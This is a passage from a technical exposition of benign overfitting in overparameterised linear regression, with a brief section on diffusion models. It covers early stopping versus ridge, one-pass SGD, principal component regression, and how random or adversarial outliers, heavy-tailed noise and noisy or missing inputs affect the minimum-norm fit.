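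This happens when n is well above d/γ² (5 here) and well below d/γ (500 here). Any linear combination of the training inputs that predicts well must then have a large training error. With the variances of the running example, the upper limit would be about 100, far below n = 1,000, so the exact fit already keeps most of the signal. Multiplying the fit by c has the same effect in this model as the negative ridge penalties discussed earlier. Ranade and Sahai show that one pass of stochastic gradient descent with a large step size gets close to the best such predictor. A nonlinear combination of the training examples can avoid the large training error.

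### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. During training, a network learns the score of images with added noise, which is the direction in which their probability density rises fastest. The training loss resembles that of regression, but Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026) proved in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* that the training and test losses cannot both be small unless n grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension of the data.

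At low noise levels, the noisy training images form tight clusters around the originals, while the true distribution is spread out. Their scores are very different, so no network can match both. If the lowest noise level has standard deviation τ, the data have d coordinates and the intrinsic dimension is d′, one version of the bound requires

n ≥ (8τ√d)^(−d′/2).

The bound holds for every network architecture, and Farghly and colleagues conclude that benign overfitting does not occur in most practical settings. But the constants make the bound weak for small images. A 32 × 32 colour image has d = 3,072, and a common lower cut-off gives τ of about 0.0045. The expression in brackets is then about 2, so the bound requires less than one example. Experiments on images of this size provide more direct evidence. As the researchers widened a network trained to convergence, its output went from poor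 images to good new ones and then towards copies of the training images. The test loss fell and then rose, with no second descent.

In regression, the minimum-norm fit has no component in directions absent from the training inputs. A linear diffusion model differs because the noise added in training gives every direction some variance, so only one linear solution minimises the loss. In a direction where the training data do not vary, that solution has coefficient −1/τ². If the true data have variance 1 in that direction, the correct coefficient is −1/(1 + τ²). At τ² = 0.01, the learned coefficient is −100 and the correct one is −0.99, and this direction alone adds about 9,900 to the test loss.

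In practice, a single network usually handles all noise levels. In the linear model, sharing one set of coefficients across levels acts like a ridge penalty at low noise levels and keeps the test loss bounded. It also stops the training loss from reaching its minimum at each level.

### What carries over to neural networks?

The kernel results apply most directly to extremely wide networks, because training a network in the limit of infinite width is equivalent to regression with its neural tangent kernel. For fully connected networks with the common ReLU activation, max(0, z), this kernel's eigenvalues decay at the same rate as the Laplace kernel's when the inputs lie on a sphere. The theory therefore predicts tempered overfitting, in which noise does less harm when the data have a higher intrinsic dimension.

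Mallinar and colleagues found the same pattern in networks of ordinary width. They trained image classifiers to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, with some training labels flipped, until the networks fitted every label. Larger training sets did not remove the effect of the flipped labels. Test error approached a limit that rose by about one percentage point for each additional percentage point of flipped labels. Even when the correct label was the same for every input, a few wrong labels kept a three-layer network from learning to always predict it. These data sets were of moderate size, and it remains open whether interpolating networks overfit benignly on other tasks.

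Theorems that prove near-optimal prediction for interpolating networks cover a different case. Mallinar and colleagues cite a result by Frei and others for two-layer networks, which requires n to be at most on the order of the input dimension, whereas n is about 16 times the dimension for CIFAR-10. Linear regression shows how a network could fit noise without predicting badly, but it gives no reason to expect the remaining harm from that noise to disappear as the data set grows.

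## Is it better to stop training early than to fit the noise?

Gradient descent reaches the minimum-norm interpolator only at the end of training. Before then, it passes through solutions that fit only part of the noise, and one of these usually predicts better than the exact fit. In the running example, stopping at the best time cuts the excess risk by about 30%. Overfitting does much more harm with the same features and 50 times as many examples, and stopping at the best time then cuts the excess risk by a factor of about 3,000.

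### Strong directions come first

Each step of gradient descent multiplies the residual vector by I − ηXXᵀ, so along a unit eigenvector u of XXᵀ with eigenvalue s, it multiplies the residual by 1 − ηs. The run starts from zero, where the residual is y itself, so after t steps the residual along u is (1 − ηs)ᵗ uᵀy. The run has therefore fitted a fraction

1 − (1 − ηs)ᵗ

of the responses in that direction. Directions with large s come first. With small steps, only the total step length τ = ηt matters, and the fraction becomes 1 − exp(−sτ).

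An estimator of this kind is a spectral filter, which multiplies the exact fit's component in each direction by a factor that depends only on s. Ridge regression with penalty μ is also a spectral filter, with factor s/(s + μ). If μ = 1/τ, the two treat weak directions almost identically. At sτ = 0.1, gradient descent fits 9.5% of the component and ridge fits 9.1%. But at sτ = 5, gradient descent fits 99.3% and ridge 83%, because the unfitted share falls exponentially in s for gradient descent and only like 1/s for ridge.

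Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) express the same difference as a penalty in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*. Gradient descent with tiny steps, stopped at time τ, gives exactly the solution of a ridge regression whose penalty in each direction is s/(exp(sτ) − 1). This penalty is almost zero where s is much larger than 1/τ and close to 1/τ where s is much smaller.

### Early stopping in the running example

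In the running example, XXᵀ has ten eigenvalues of about 1,100, which belong to the strong features, and 990 of about 100. Along the 990 weak directions, the responses are almost all noise. At τ = 0.003, gradient descent has fitted 96% of the responses' component along the ten strong directions and 26% of their component along the weak ones.

Call these two fractions a and b. Repeating the earlier calculation with them gives

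excess risk ≈ (1 − a/1.1)²‖θ*‖² + 0.008a²σ² + 0.010b²σ².

The three terms are the lost signal, the noise in the ten strong coefficients and the noise that the weak features have memorised. The division by 1.1 is the shrinkage that the weak features cause. For ‖θ*‖² = σ² = 1:

| Total step length τ | Strong part fitted | Weak part fitted | Lost signal | Fitted noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
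| 0.001 | 67% | 10% | 0.155 | 0.004 | 0.159 |
| 0.003 | 96% | 26% | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| 0.005 | 99.6% | 39% | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 63% | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| 0.03 | 100% | 95% | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| no stopping | 100% | 100% | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.027 |

The best time to stop is close to τ = 0.005, or 50 steps of size 0.0001. Even then, the average squared training error is about 0.36, below the noise variance of 1, so the model has already fitted much of the noise.

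The gain from stopping early is large as a share of the excess risk but small as a share of the test error, which falls from 1.027 to 1.019. Stopping much too early is far worse than not stopping at all. At τ = 0.001, the excess risk is six times that of the exact fit.

People usually hold back some examples as a validation set and stop training when the error on them starts to rise. Here that would take a lot of validation data, because with 1,000 examples the difference of 0.008 between the best stopping point and the exact fit is only about two standard errors.

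Ridge regression does worse than early stopping here because a single penalty cannot treat the two groups of directions differently enough. Ridge needs μ = 150 to fit only 40% of the weak part, but it then fits only 88% of the strong part, which raises the excess risk to 0.048. Gradient descent stopped at τ = 0.005 corresponds to a penalty of about 4.5 on the strong directions and 154 on the weak ones.

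The comparison changes with the amount of noise. In units of σ²:

| Signal variance ÷ noise variance | Exact fit | Best ridge penalty | Best stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 0.102 | 0.070 | 0.095 |

In the last row, ridge does better because its best penalty is negative. Early stopping with small steps can only add to the shrinkage caused by the weak features, so its error from lost signal never falls below 0.008‖θ*‖².

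Early stopping matters much more when the exact fit predicts poorly. With 50,000 examples of the same 100,010 features, the exact fit has an excess risk of about σ². The strong eigenvalues are now about 50,000, while the weak ones still average 100. Gradient descent stopped at τ = 0.0001 fits more than 99% of the strong part and about 1% of the weak part. With unit signal and noise, its excess risk is about 0.0003.

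### Is gradient descent ever much worse than ridge?

Ali and colleagues compared the two methods at μ = 1/τ. In each direction, let x = sτ. Gradient descent leaves a share exp(−x) of the signal unfitted, which is never more than ridge's share, 1/(1 + x). It fits a share 1 − exp(−x), which is never more than 1.2985 times ridge's share, x/(1 + x). The error from fitted noise is proportional to the square of the fitted share, so it is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times ridge's. Summed over all directions, the total error of gradient descent is therefore at most 1.69 times that of ridge, for every stopping time and every signal.

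This argument applies to the error in the coefficients and the error of predictions at the training inputs, but not to predictions at fresh inputs. The principal directions of a finite sample differ from those of the distribution, so the total error at fresh inputs is no longer a sum of separate errors along each direction. For fresh inputs, Ali and colleagues proved the factor of 1.69 only on average over signals with no preferred direction. For such signals, well-tuned early stopping is never better than well-tuned ridge regression and at most 22% worse. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the lowest errors of the two methods differed by only 0.4%.

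Assuming that the signal has no preferred direction excludes the most interesting cases, including the running example. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction. It assumes a correct linear model, inputs with independent subgaussian components along their principal directions, and a bounded ratio of signal variance to noise variance. Under these assumptions, for every ridge penalty μ ≥ 0, there is a stopping time at which gradient descent's excess risk is within a constant factor of ridge's. That stopping time is again τ = 1/μ, unless ridge fits so much noise that predicting zero would do about as well. The theorem gives no value for the constant, which depends on the bound on the signal-to-noise ratio and may exceed 1.69.

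The reverse is false, and ridge can be worse by a power of n even with the best penalty. Suppose that the input variances fall like k^(−a) with a > 1, and that

Σ λᵢ^(1−2r) θᵢ*²

is bounded for some r ≥ 0. A larger r means that the signal lies more heavily in the high-variance directions. The excess risk of well-stopped gradient descent falls at least as fast as n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)), which is the best worst-case rate that any method can achieve. Ridge matches this rate only up to r = 1. For larger r, there are problems on which it does no better than n^(−2a/(1+2a)).

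With a = 1.5 and r = 3, the exponents are 0.9 for gradient descent and 0.75 for ridge. Going from a thousand examples to a million divides the error by about 500 for gradient descent and 180 for ridge. The cause is the same as in the running example. Ridge removes a fraction of roughly μ/s of the signal even in the strongest directions, so the penalty must be small to preserve the signal, and a small penalty lets in more noise.

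These spectra are too steep for benign overfitting, but the early-stopped fit still converges to the best linear predictor whenever r > 0.

Classification gives another reason to stop early, because the coefficients keep growing under the logistic loss and make the predicted probabilities too confident. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that, with an ideal stopping time, the excess logistic loss and the excess classification error both tend to zero for every correctly specified logistic model. That stopping time depends on the unknown data distribution.

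### One pass of stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can limit the fitted noise by using each example only once. It visits the examples in turn and updates

θ ← θ + ηxᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ).

In *Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2021) analysed this method with a constant step size, taking the average of all n iterates as the final estimate. The step size must be less than 1/(α·V), where V is the total variance of the inputs and α depends on their fourth moments (α = 3 for normal inputs). Let k be the number of directions with variance at least 1/(ηn). If η is at most half its limit and the run starts from zero, the excess risk is at most a constant times

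Σᵢ≤ₖ θᵢ*²/(λᵢη²n²) + Σᵢ>ₖ λᵢθᵢ*² + (σ² + A)(k/n + nη²·Σᵢ>ₖ λᵢ²),

where

A = Σᵢ≤ₖ θᵢ*²/(ηn) + Σᵢ>ₖ λᵢθᵢ*².

The sums before the bracket are the signal that one pass does not learn. A acts like additional noise because single examples push the coefficients in different random directions, even when the responses contain no errors. For normal inputs and noise, Zou and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form, so only the constants can improve.

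The minimum-norm bound has almost the same noise term, k/n + n·Σᵢ>ₖ λᵢ²/Tₖ², where Tₖ is the total variance of the weak directions. The SGD bound has 1/η in place of Tₖ. Because 1/η always exceeds the total variance of all the directions, the step size damps the noise even when the weak directions have too little variance to do so.

SGD can therefore predict well even when the spectrum decays too fast for benign overfitting. For λₖ = 1/k² and a true coefficient vector of bounded length, SGD's excess risk falls at least as fast as n^(−1/2). For exponentially decaying variances, the rate is log(n)/n.

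One pass doesn't fit the data exactly, so this is not benign overfitting in the strict sense, despite the paper's title. An update changes the prediction for its own example by η‖xᵢ‖² times the residual. For normal inputs, ‖xᵢ‖² averages V, so the change is less than a third of the residual on average. In some of the simulations, the training error fell below the noise variance and the test error stayed low, but the fitted models still did not fit the data exactly.

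The limit on η can also prevent SGD from learning the signal in one pass. The running example has a total variance of 110, so the theorem requires η < 1/330. At η = 1/660, the averaged estimate misses about half of each strong coefficient, and the lost signal alone adds 0.27‖θ*‖² to the excess risk. Much of this increase comes from the early iterates, and averaging only the second half of the run reduces it to 0.11‖θ*‖².

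Larger steps help more. With η = 1/110 and the same half-run average, SGD misses only about 0.2% of each coefficient. Calculating its noise gives an excess risk of about 0.023 for unit signal and noise, which is between the excess risks of the best early stop and the exact fit.

In *The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared this half-run average with ridge regression on normally distributed inputs. SGD needs only about log²(n) times as many examples to match the best ridge fit if the signal and noise variances are comparable, the input variances fall no faster than 1/k, and the number of features is at most a constant times n. For some problems, ridge needs almost n² examples to match SGD with n examples.

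In one such problem, all the signal lies in a single direction of variance 1, and there are many equal weak directions whose squared variances add up to about 1. Let M be ridge's total penalty, including the part that the weak directions supply. Ridge's excess risk is of order M²/n² + n/M², and this sum is at least 2/√n for every M. SGD with a step size of about log(n)/n learns the strong direction exponentially fast, and its error is only of order log²(n)/n.

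SGD does badly if the signal lies in a direction of very low variance. The gradient in that direction is tiny, so the number of examples SGD needs is on the order of one divided by the variance. Ordinary least squares does not have this problem when there are only two features.

### Can one pass beat many?

Well-tuned gradient descent can do worse than SGD, even though it can keep training after SGD has used all its examples. Wu and colleagues found a case that resembles the running example, with one strong feature of variance n^(−0.9), which carries a signal of variance 1, and at least n² weak features with a total variance of about 1.

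The weak features act like a ridge penalty of 1, as in the running example, while the squared length of the strong feature's column is about n^0.1. Gradient descent therefore shrinks the strong coefficient by a fraction of about n^(−0.1), and its excess risk is at least of order n^(−0.2). Stopping early only increases this fraction. One-pass SGD has an excess risk of order log(n)/n.

The two methods differ because gradient descent reuses the same examples. The weak features fit part of each response, including some of the signal, which leaves a smaller residual for fitting the strong coefficient. In one-pass SGD, every example is new, and its weak features are nearly orthogonal to those of all earlier examples. The weak coefficients' fit to earlier examples therefore hardly affects the new prediction, and the residual still contains all the signal that the strong coefficient does not yet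 fit.

SGD's advantage over gradient descent holds in the limit but does not appear at ordinary sample sizes. Wu and colleagues start with a step size of about 1/4 and halve it repeatedly during the pass, which leaves about exp(−n^0.1/(2·log n)) of the strong coefficient unlearned. At n = 1,000,000 this is about 87%, compared with about 20% for gradient descent. In a noiseless version of the problem, SGD overtakes gradient descent only at around 10³⁰ examples.

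For spectra that fall quickly and without long flat stretches, such as k^(−a) with a > 1 or an exponential, gradient descent is never more than a constant factor worse than one-pass SGD and is sometimes much better. These spectra also rule out benign overfitting. The many weak directions that make an exact fit harmless also give one-pass SGD its advantage.

SGD loses this advantage if it instead draws examples at random, with repeats, from a fixed training set. Zou, Wu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Risk Bounds of Multi-Pass SGD for Least Squares in the Interpolation Regime* that its expected excess risk equals that of gradient descent with the same step size and number of steps, plus a positive fluctuation error. Because the update is linear in θ, the average of SGD over its random draws follows the path of gradient descent exactly, and the scatter around that path can only add error.

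SGD still needs less computation than gradient descent. For variances that fall like 1/k², it takes about √n times as many steps to reach the same order of error, but each step uses one example instead of n. It therefore computes about √n times fewer gradients, up to logarithmic factors.

### A sharper cut-off

Gradient descent has to fit some noise in the weak directions while it learns the strong ones. Principal component regression avoids this by fitting every direction with s above a threshold completely and ignoring the rest. In the running example, keeping the top ten directions gives an excess risk of about 0.017, compared with 0.019 for the best early stop. The principal directions of the sample contain a little of the weak features, so principal component regression still shrinks the strong coefficients by 9%.

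Kim, Fu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Principal Component Regression Dominates All Monotone Spectral Filters for Linear Regression* that this advantage is general. They compared principal component regression with every filter whose factor lies between 0 and 1 and never decreases as s grows, a class that includes ridge and gradient descent with small steps. Under assumptions similar to those of Wu and colleagues, principal component regression with the best threshold is at most a constant factor worse than any of them. For some problems, its excess risk is smaller than that of ridge or gradient descent by a factor of order √n, because it fits no noise in the directions it drops.

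The class excludes filters with factors above 1, such as ridge with a negative penalty. In the running example, when the signal variance is ten times the noise variance, principal component regression has an excess risk of about 0.092σ², compared with 0.070σ² for ridge with the best negative penalty.

Gradient descent can also produce factors above 1 if its steps are large enough to overshoot. In the running example, each step of size 0.00133 multiplies the strong residual by about −0.46. After three steps, the run has fitted about 110% of the strong part, which approximately cancels the 9% shrinkage. The cancellation is not exact because the ten strong eigenvalues are not exactly equal. Wu and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent with such oscillating steps would match ridge regression up to a constant factor, even when negative ridge penalties are allowed.

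## What do outliers do if they are placed at random?

An interpolating model reproduces every outlier in its training data. Outliers that are independent of the inputs affect new predictions much less, because the minimum-norm fit dilutes them as it does ordinary noise. In the running example, shifting 5% of the responses by 10 adds about 0.09 to the excess risk. The added risk grows with the square of the shift, so a shift of 100 adds about 9.

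### Why random outliers count as noise

Write the errors as ξ = w + o again, ordinary noise plus outliers. Because the minimum-norm fit is linear in the responses, fitting them adds ξᵀMξ to the excess risk, where

M = (XXᵀ)⁻¹ XΣXᵀ (XXᵀ)⁻¹.

Now hold the errors fixed and average over the inputs. Assume that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution that is symmetric about zero, so that flipping the sign of any example's inputs leaves the distribution unchanged. Flipping the inputs of example i reverses the sign of Mᵢⱼ for every other example j, so these entries average zero. The diagonal entries all have the same average. Flipping all the inputs at once shows that the interaction between the errors and the lost signal also averages zero. What remains is

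average excess risk = average bias + (‖ξ‖²/n) · average of trace(M).

This is the earlier formula for ordinary noise with the noise energy ‖ξ‖²/n in place of σ². It holds for errors of any size in any positions, as long as the errors do not depend on the inputs.

In the running example, the trace is about k/n + n/p = 0.02, or 0.018 when we include the shrinkage. With equal-variance features, the error from random outliers peaks near p = n and then falls as we add features, as does the error from ordinary noise.

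A single error of 10 changes the prediction for a new input by only about 0.04. About half of the squared change comes from the strong coefficients and half from the weak ones. Fifty such changes with random signs add up to about 0.3, whose square is the 0.09 given above. This is an average over training sets, and individual sets typically differ from it by about 0.02. For unit signal and ordinary noise:

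| Outliers | Energy ‖o‖²/n | Added excess risk | Total excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.027 |
| 5% shifted by 10 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 50% shifted by 10 | 50 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 5% shifted by 100 | 500 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| One response shifted by 1,000 | 1,000 | 18 | 18 |

Always predicting zero has an excess risk of 1. With 5% of responses corrupted, the exact fit has a higher excess risk than that once the shift is a little over 30. The last row reflects the breakdown point of 1/n, which means that one corrupted response can increase the error without limit, even when its position is random.

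If the outliers have bounded size, the error they add vanishes whenever the error from ordinary noise does, whatever fraction of the responses they affect. In the enlarged example with n = 10,000 and ten million weak features, the trace is about 0.002. Shifting 5% of the responses by 10 adds 0.01, but shifting them by 100 still adds about 1. If the example keeps growing in the same way, the trace falls like 1/n, so the error added by outliers in a fixed share of responses still vanishes if their size grows more slowly than √n.

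The argument relies on the Euclidean norm. With the ℓ1 norm, a single random outlier can move the strong coefficients, as in the ±1 construction of Barzilai and Shamir.

### Outliers that all point the same way

The symmetry assumption excludes an intercept, which acts as a feature that equals 1 for every example. Shifting 5% of the responses upwards by 10 raises the average response by 0.5, which raises the fitted intercept. In the running example, with the implicit penalty of 100, the intercept is about 0.45 too high. This adds 0.21 to the excess risk, on top of the 0.09 from the other features.

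Collecting more data does not remove this error, because the intercept converges to the wrong average. Its contribution to the excess risk approaches 0.25. If the outliers are equally likely to be positive or negative, the error in the intercept averages zero and shrinks with n, as it does for any other coefficient.

Features whose averages are far from zero can act as an intercept. In *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, Werner (2026) simulated upward outliers with features of mean 5, and the test error stayed high after the peak at p = n instead of falling.

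### Stopping early

Early stopping helps more when there are outliers, because the exact fit has more noise to memorise. With 5% of responses shifted by 10 and unit signal and ordinary noise, the noise energy is 6. Putting this in place of σ² in the earlier formula for a run stopped at total step length τ gives:

| Total step length τ | Lost signal | Noise in strong coefficients | Noise in weak coefficients | Excess risk |
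|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.155 | 0.022 | 0.001 | 0.178 |
| 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.066 |
| 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.009 | 0.067 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| no stopping | 0.008 | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.118 |

Stopping at τ = 0.003 reduces the excess risk from about 0.12 to 0.07. The best stopping time is slightly later, near 0.0035, compared with 0.005 without outliers.

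Nearly all of the gain comes from the weak coefficients. At τ = 0.003, gradient descent has fitted only about a quarter of each outlier, so a response that is off by 10 still has a residual of roughly 7. The ten strong coefficients are almost as noisy as before, because gradient descent fits the strong directions first, including whatever part of the outliers lies along them. Least squares on the ten strong features alone would have the same problem, with an excess risk of about 0.06.

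A validation set that contains the same kind of outliers can still help choose the stopping time, because its outliers add the same amount, on average, to the measured error of every candidate. However, they make the comparison noisier. With 1,000 validation examples, the 0.05 difference in error between the fit at τ = 0.003 and the exact fit is about two standard errors, but it would be more than four if the validation responses had only ordinary noise.

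Early stopping helps little when the outliers are very large. If the shifts are 100 instead of 10, it is best to stop almost immediately, after fitting less than a fifth of the strong part. The excess risk is then still above 0.8, which is only slightly better than always predicting zero.

### Heavy-tailed noise

Dilution also works for heavy-tailed noise if its variance is finite. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has a variance of 3, and the largest of 1,000 such errors is typically between 12 and 20. Yet fitting them in the running example adds an average of only 3 × 0.018 ≈ 0.055 to the prediction error, because the noise distribution affects this average only through its variance.

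A finite variance is also enough for a simple guarantee. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 100 times its average at most 1% of the time. So if the average extra error from fitting noise tends to zero, the extra error on a typical data set does too, however heavy the noise's tails. Factors like 100 are very loose, though, and stronger assumptions about the noise can replace them with constants.

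Bartlett and colleagues assume subgaussian noise, which can include bounded outliers if their mean is zero. But when outliers are rare, the subgaussian scale in the upper bound can be much larger than the standard deviation. If 5% of responses are shifted by the same amount, the squared scale of the outliers is about three times their variance, and if only 0.1% are, it is about 72 times.

Lecué and Shang (2023), in *A geometrical viewpoint on the benign overfitting property*, proved a bound that uses the variance itself. They require independent errors with mean zero and variance σ² that satisfy, for some r > 4,

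(E|ξᵢ|^r)^(1/r) ≤ κσ.

This is what "more than four moments" means. Student's t distribution meets the condition with five degrees of freedom, but not with four or fewer. The condition compares the size of the tails with the noise's own standard deviation, so for outliers of equal size and random sign, κ depends on how common they are, not how large. With r = 5, κ must be about 2.5 if 5% of the points are outliers and about 8 if 0.1% are.

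The results assume bounds on roughly the first log n moments of the inputs. In every direction, moments up to order R·log n, for some constant R, can exceed those implied by the variance by at most a limited factor, which may grow with the order. At n = 1,000, log n is about 7. A subgaussian assumption would require such bounds for moments of every order, and robust statistics often requires them for about log p moments, which would be 11.5 here. The inputs must also be symmetric, with independent components after rescaling.

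Under these conditions, the excess risk is at most a constant times the sum of Tsigler and Bartlett's bias and variance bounds, with k = k\* and no ridge penalty. Lecué and Shang obtained the same rate for normal inputs and normal noise.

The benign condition stays the same because the proof uses only a few properties of the data. As before, the weak part of XXᵀ must be close to a multiple of the identity. In the strong directions, the sample variances must be close to the true ones. The only requirement on the noise is that its squared length, after passing through the fit, is at most a constant times its average. Lecué and Shang first used these properties to prove their result for normal data, then showed that each also holds under the weaker moment conditions. The hardest step was extending the Dvoretzky–Milman theorem, a result about nearly round slices of convex bodies, to heavy-tailed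 inputs.

For normal data, Lecué and Shang also proved a matching lower bound for every true coefficient vector. Tsigler and Bartlett's comparable bound held only on average over random signs of the coefficients. Lecué and Shang's two bounds therefore determine, up to constants, when overfitting is benign for normal data.

With heavier tails, the theorem guarantees the bound with lower probability. For normal data, the probability of failure is at most a constant times exp(−c·k\*), for some constant c. Under the moment conditions, the limit on this probability includes a term 1/k\*, so with ten strong directions the theorem cannot guarantee that the bound holds more than 90% of the time. When k\* stays fixed, Markov's inequality can give a higher-probability guarantee for the noise, but with a larger bound.

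If the variance is infinite, dilution can fail completely. For 1,000 errors from the standard Cauchy distribution, the noise energy is typically about 1,400, which adds about 26 to the excess risk. More data does not help, because the typical energy grows in proportion to n. In the enlarged example with n = 10,000, it is about 14,000 and adds about 28 to the excess risk. Extra weak features cannot fix this either, because the noise in the ten strong coefficients alone contributes between 11 and 14.

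### Heavy tails with an explicit penalty

An explicit penalty lets squared-error regression tolerate heavy-tailed noise on a wider range of spectra. In *Regularized least squares learning with heavy-tailed noise is minimax optimal*, Mollenhauer, Mücke and colleagues (2025) studied kernel ridge regression with noise that has mean zero given the input and at least three finite moments. The noise may otherwise depend on the input, but the kernel must be bounded.

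Suppose again that the input variances fall like k^(−a), and let r measure how heavily the signal lies in the high-variance directions, as in the comparison of ridge with early stopping. For r between ½ and 1, the excess risk still falls at least as fast as n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)), the best worst-case rate for light-tailed noise. The same penalty achieves this rate as for light-tailed noise, so the user can choose it without knowing how heavy the tails are.

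Heavy tails matter at small sample sizes or when the user wants very high confidence. The bound contains the larger of two terms, one that behaves as if the noise were light-tailed and one that reflects rare large errors. For noise with standard deviation 2 and third absolute moment 10, setting an unknown constant to 1 gives the following sample sizes at which the light-tailed term takes over in the simpler version of the bound:

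| Confidence | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 60 |
| 99.9% | about 2,400 |
| 99.99% | about 117,000 |

If the noise also has a finite fifth absolute moment, of 100 for example, about 18 examples are enough even at 99.99%.

The result does not extend to interpolation. With a = 1.5 and r = 1, the required penalty grows like n^0.625. By the earlier formula for tempered overfitting, an exact fit on this spectrum has an excess risk of about 0.5σ² however much data there is, even if the noise is normal.

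### Random errors in the inputs

The effect of a random error in an input depends on which feature it affects. In the running example, suppose one observation's value for a strong feature is recorded 100 too high. This single error raises the feature's sum of squares from about 1,000 to 11,000 and reduces its fitted coefficient from 91% of the true value to 9%.

The same error in a weak feature does almost no harm. It raises the squared length of that example's weak vector from 100 to about 10,100. The weighted regression that Shamir derived for the strong coefficients gives less weight to examples with longer weak vectors, so this example gets about a hundredth of its former weight. An error in a randomly chosen feature affects a strong feature only about once in 10,000 times.

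Small errors spread over all the examples have a different effect. If every strong feature has independent measurement error of variance 0.1, its sum of squares rises to about 1,100, but its relationship with the response does not strengthen. The fit recovers 1,000/1,200, or 83%, of each coefficient, and the lost signal rises from 0.008‖θ\*‖² to 0.028‖θ\*‖². More data averages out random errors in the responses but does not fully remove this shrinkage. Even if n grows until the implicit penalty is negligible, a loss of 0.008‖θ\*‖² remains.

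This shrinkage is a mistake only if the test inputs are clean. If they contain the same measurement error, the best predictor also shrinks its coefficients, because it should rely less on unreliable features. Kausik, Srivastava and Sonthalia analysed this case in *Double Descent and Overfitting under Noisy Inputs and Distribution Shift* (2023). In their model, the true inputs lie in a fixed low-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, and the training responses contain no errors. Each training input has noise of total variance η², spread evenly over all d dimensions, and the test inputs are noisy too.

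Let sᵢ² be the sum of squares of the clean training inputs along direction i. When d exceeds n, the fit loses a share

η²/(sᵢ² + η²)

of the signal in that direction. With sᵢ² = 1,000 and η² = 100, this is the 9% of the running example. In effect, the weak features there could be measurement noise around ten true features, and that noise would act as the implicit ridge penalty.

Noise in the test inputs adds a second error. If each of their coordinates has noise variance v, and c = d/n is greater than 1, this error is about

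v · c/(c − 1) · Σᵢ θᵢ\*² sᵢ²/(sᵢ² + η²).

The factor c/(c − 1) produces a double descent peak at d = n. Kausik and colleagues compared the exact fit with the linear predictor that minimises the training error averaged over the input noise. Both errors tend to zero as n grows with c fixed, so the comparison uses their relative difference, which tends to 1/(c − 1). The exact fit has twice the error of this predictor at c = 2 and 10% more at c = 11. The paper classifies this as tempered overfitting.

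The limit requires the typical length of the clean inputs to shrink as n grows, but not too quickly. Otherwise, a remainder term in the theorem can be as large as the error the theorem describes. The noise distribution must also be unchanged by rotations, as it is for normal noise, which excludes isolated bad entries.

The researchers tested the formulas on real images with added noise, using CIFAR for training and CIFAR and two other image collections for testing. When they projected the images onto a few principal components, the predicted errors were within 1% of the measured ones on average. Without this projection, the images were only approximately low-dimensional, and the predictions were noticeably less accurate.

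### Missing entries

Missing entries are another kind of input error. Suppose that 10% of the entries in the running example are missing at random and the user replaces them with zeros, the average value of each feature. The features' sums of squares, their products with the responses and the implicit penalty all fall by about 10%, so the shrinkage of the coefficients stays the same. The part of each response that comes from missing strong features acts as noise with energy 0.1‖θ\*‖², which adds only about 0.002‖θ\*‖² to the excess risk on complete test inputs. This calculation assumes that the features are independent. If they are correlated, filling in zeros also distorts the coefficients.

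*Overparametrized linear regression with noisy and missing data* (Park and Lee, 2025) extends the risk bound of Bartlett and colleagues to such data. The new bounds apply to estimators that Park and Lee designed for the purpose. According to Werner, the proofs cover inputs with additive, mean-zero errors and inputs with entries missing completely at random. Park and Lee also consider outliers in the responses, but Werner mentions no bound for these. Park and Lee's evidence that the new estimators predict better than conventional ones comes from simulations.

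All of these results require the missing entries to be unrelated to the data. For normal inputs, Kane, Lee and Pittas (2025) showed in *Linear Regression under Missing or Corrupted Coordinates* that if an adversary can inspect the data and choose which entries to delete, the best achievable error is no smaller than if the adversary could replace them.

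## How much damage can an adversary do who sees the data?

An adversary who sees the data can choose errors that resemble a signal, and the minimum-norm fit does not dilute these as it dilutes random outliers. In the running example, shifting 5% of the responses by 10 adds about 0.09 to the excess risk if those responses are chosen at random, but about 1.2 if an adversary chooses them. Unless lost signal dominates, the excess risk is at most a constant times the noise energy, even if an adversary chooses the errors.

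### A bound that holds for any errors

An exact fit satisfies Xθ̂ = y, and y = Xθ* + ξ, so X(θ̂ − θ*) = ξ. With xᵢ for the i-th training input, this gives

(1/n) · Σᵢ (xᵢᵀθ̂ − xᵢᵀθ*)² = ‖ξ‖²/n.

On the training inputs, the fit's average squared deviation from the best linear predictor therefore equals the noise energy. The excess risk is the same average taken over fresh inputs, and for an arbitrary exact fit it could be far larger than the noise energy.

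Chinot and Lerasle (2020), in *On the robustness of the minimim ℓ2 interpolator*, proved that the minimum-norm fit avoids this problem. They assume normally distributed inputs and at most a constant fraction of n strong directions, but nothing at all about the errors. Let T_cn be the total variance left after the first cn directions, for some constant c. (They write r_cn(Σ) for this sum, which is not an effective rank.) With probability at least 1 − c₁·exp(−c₂n),

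excess risk ≤ C · max{‖θ*‖² · T_cn/n, ‖ξ‖²/n}.

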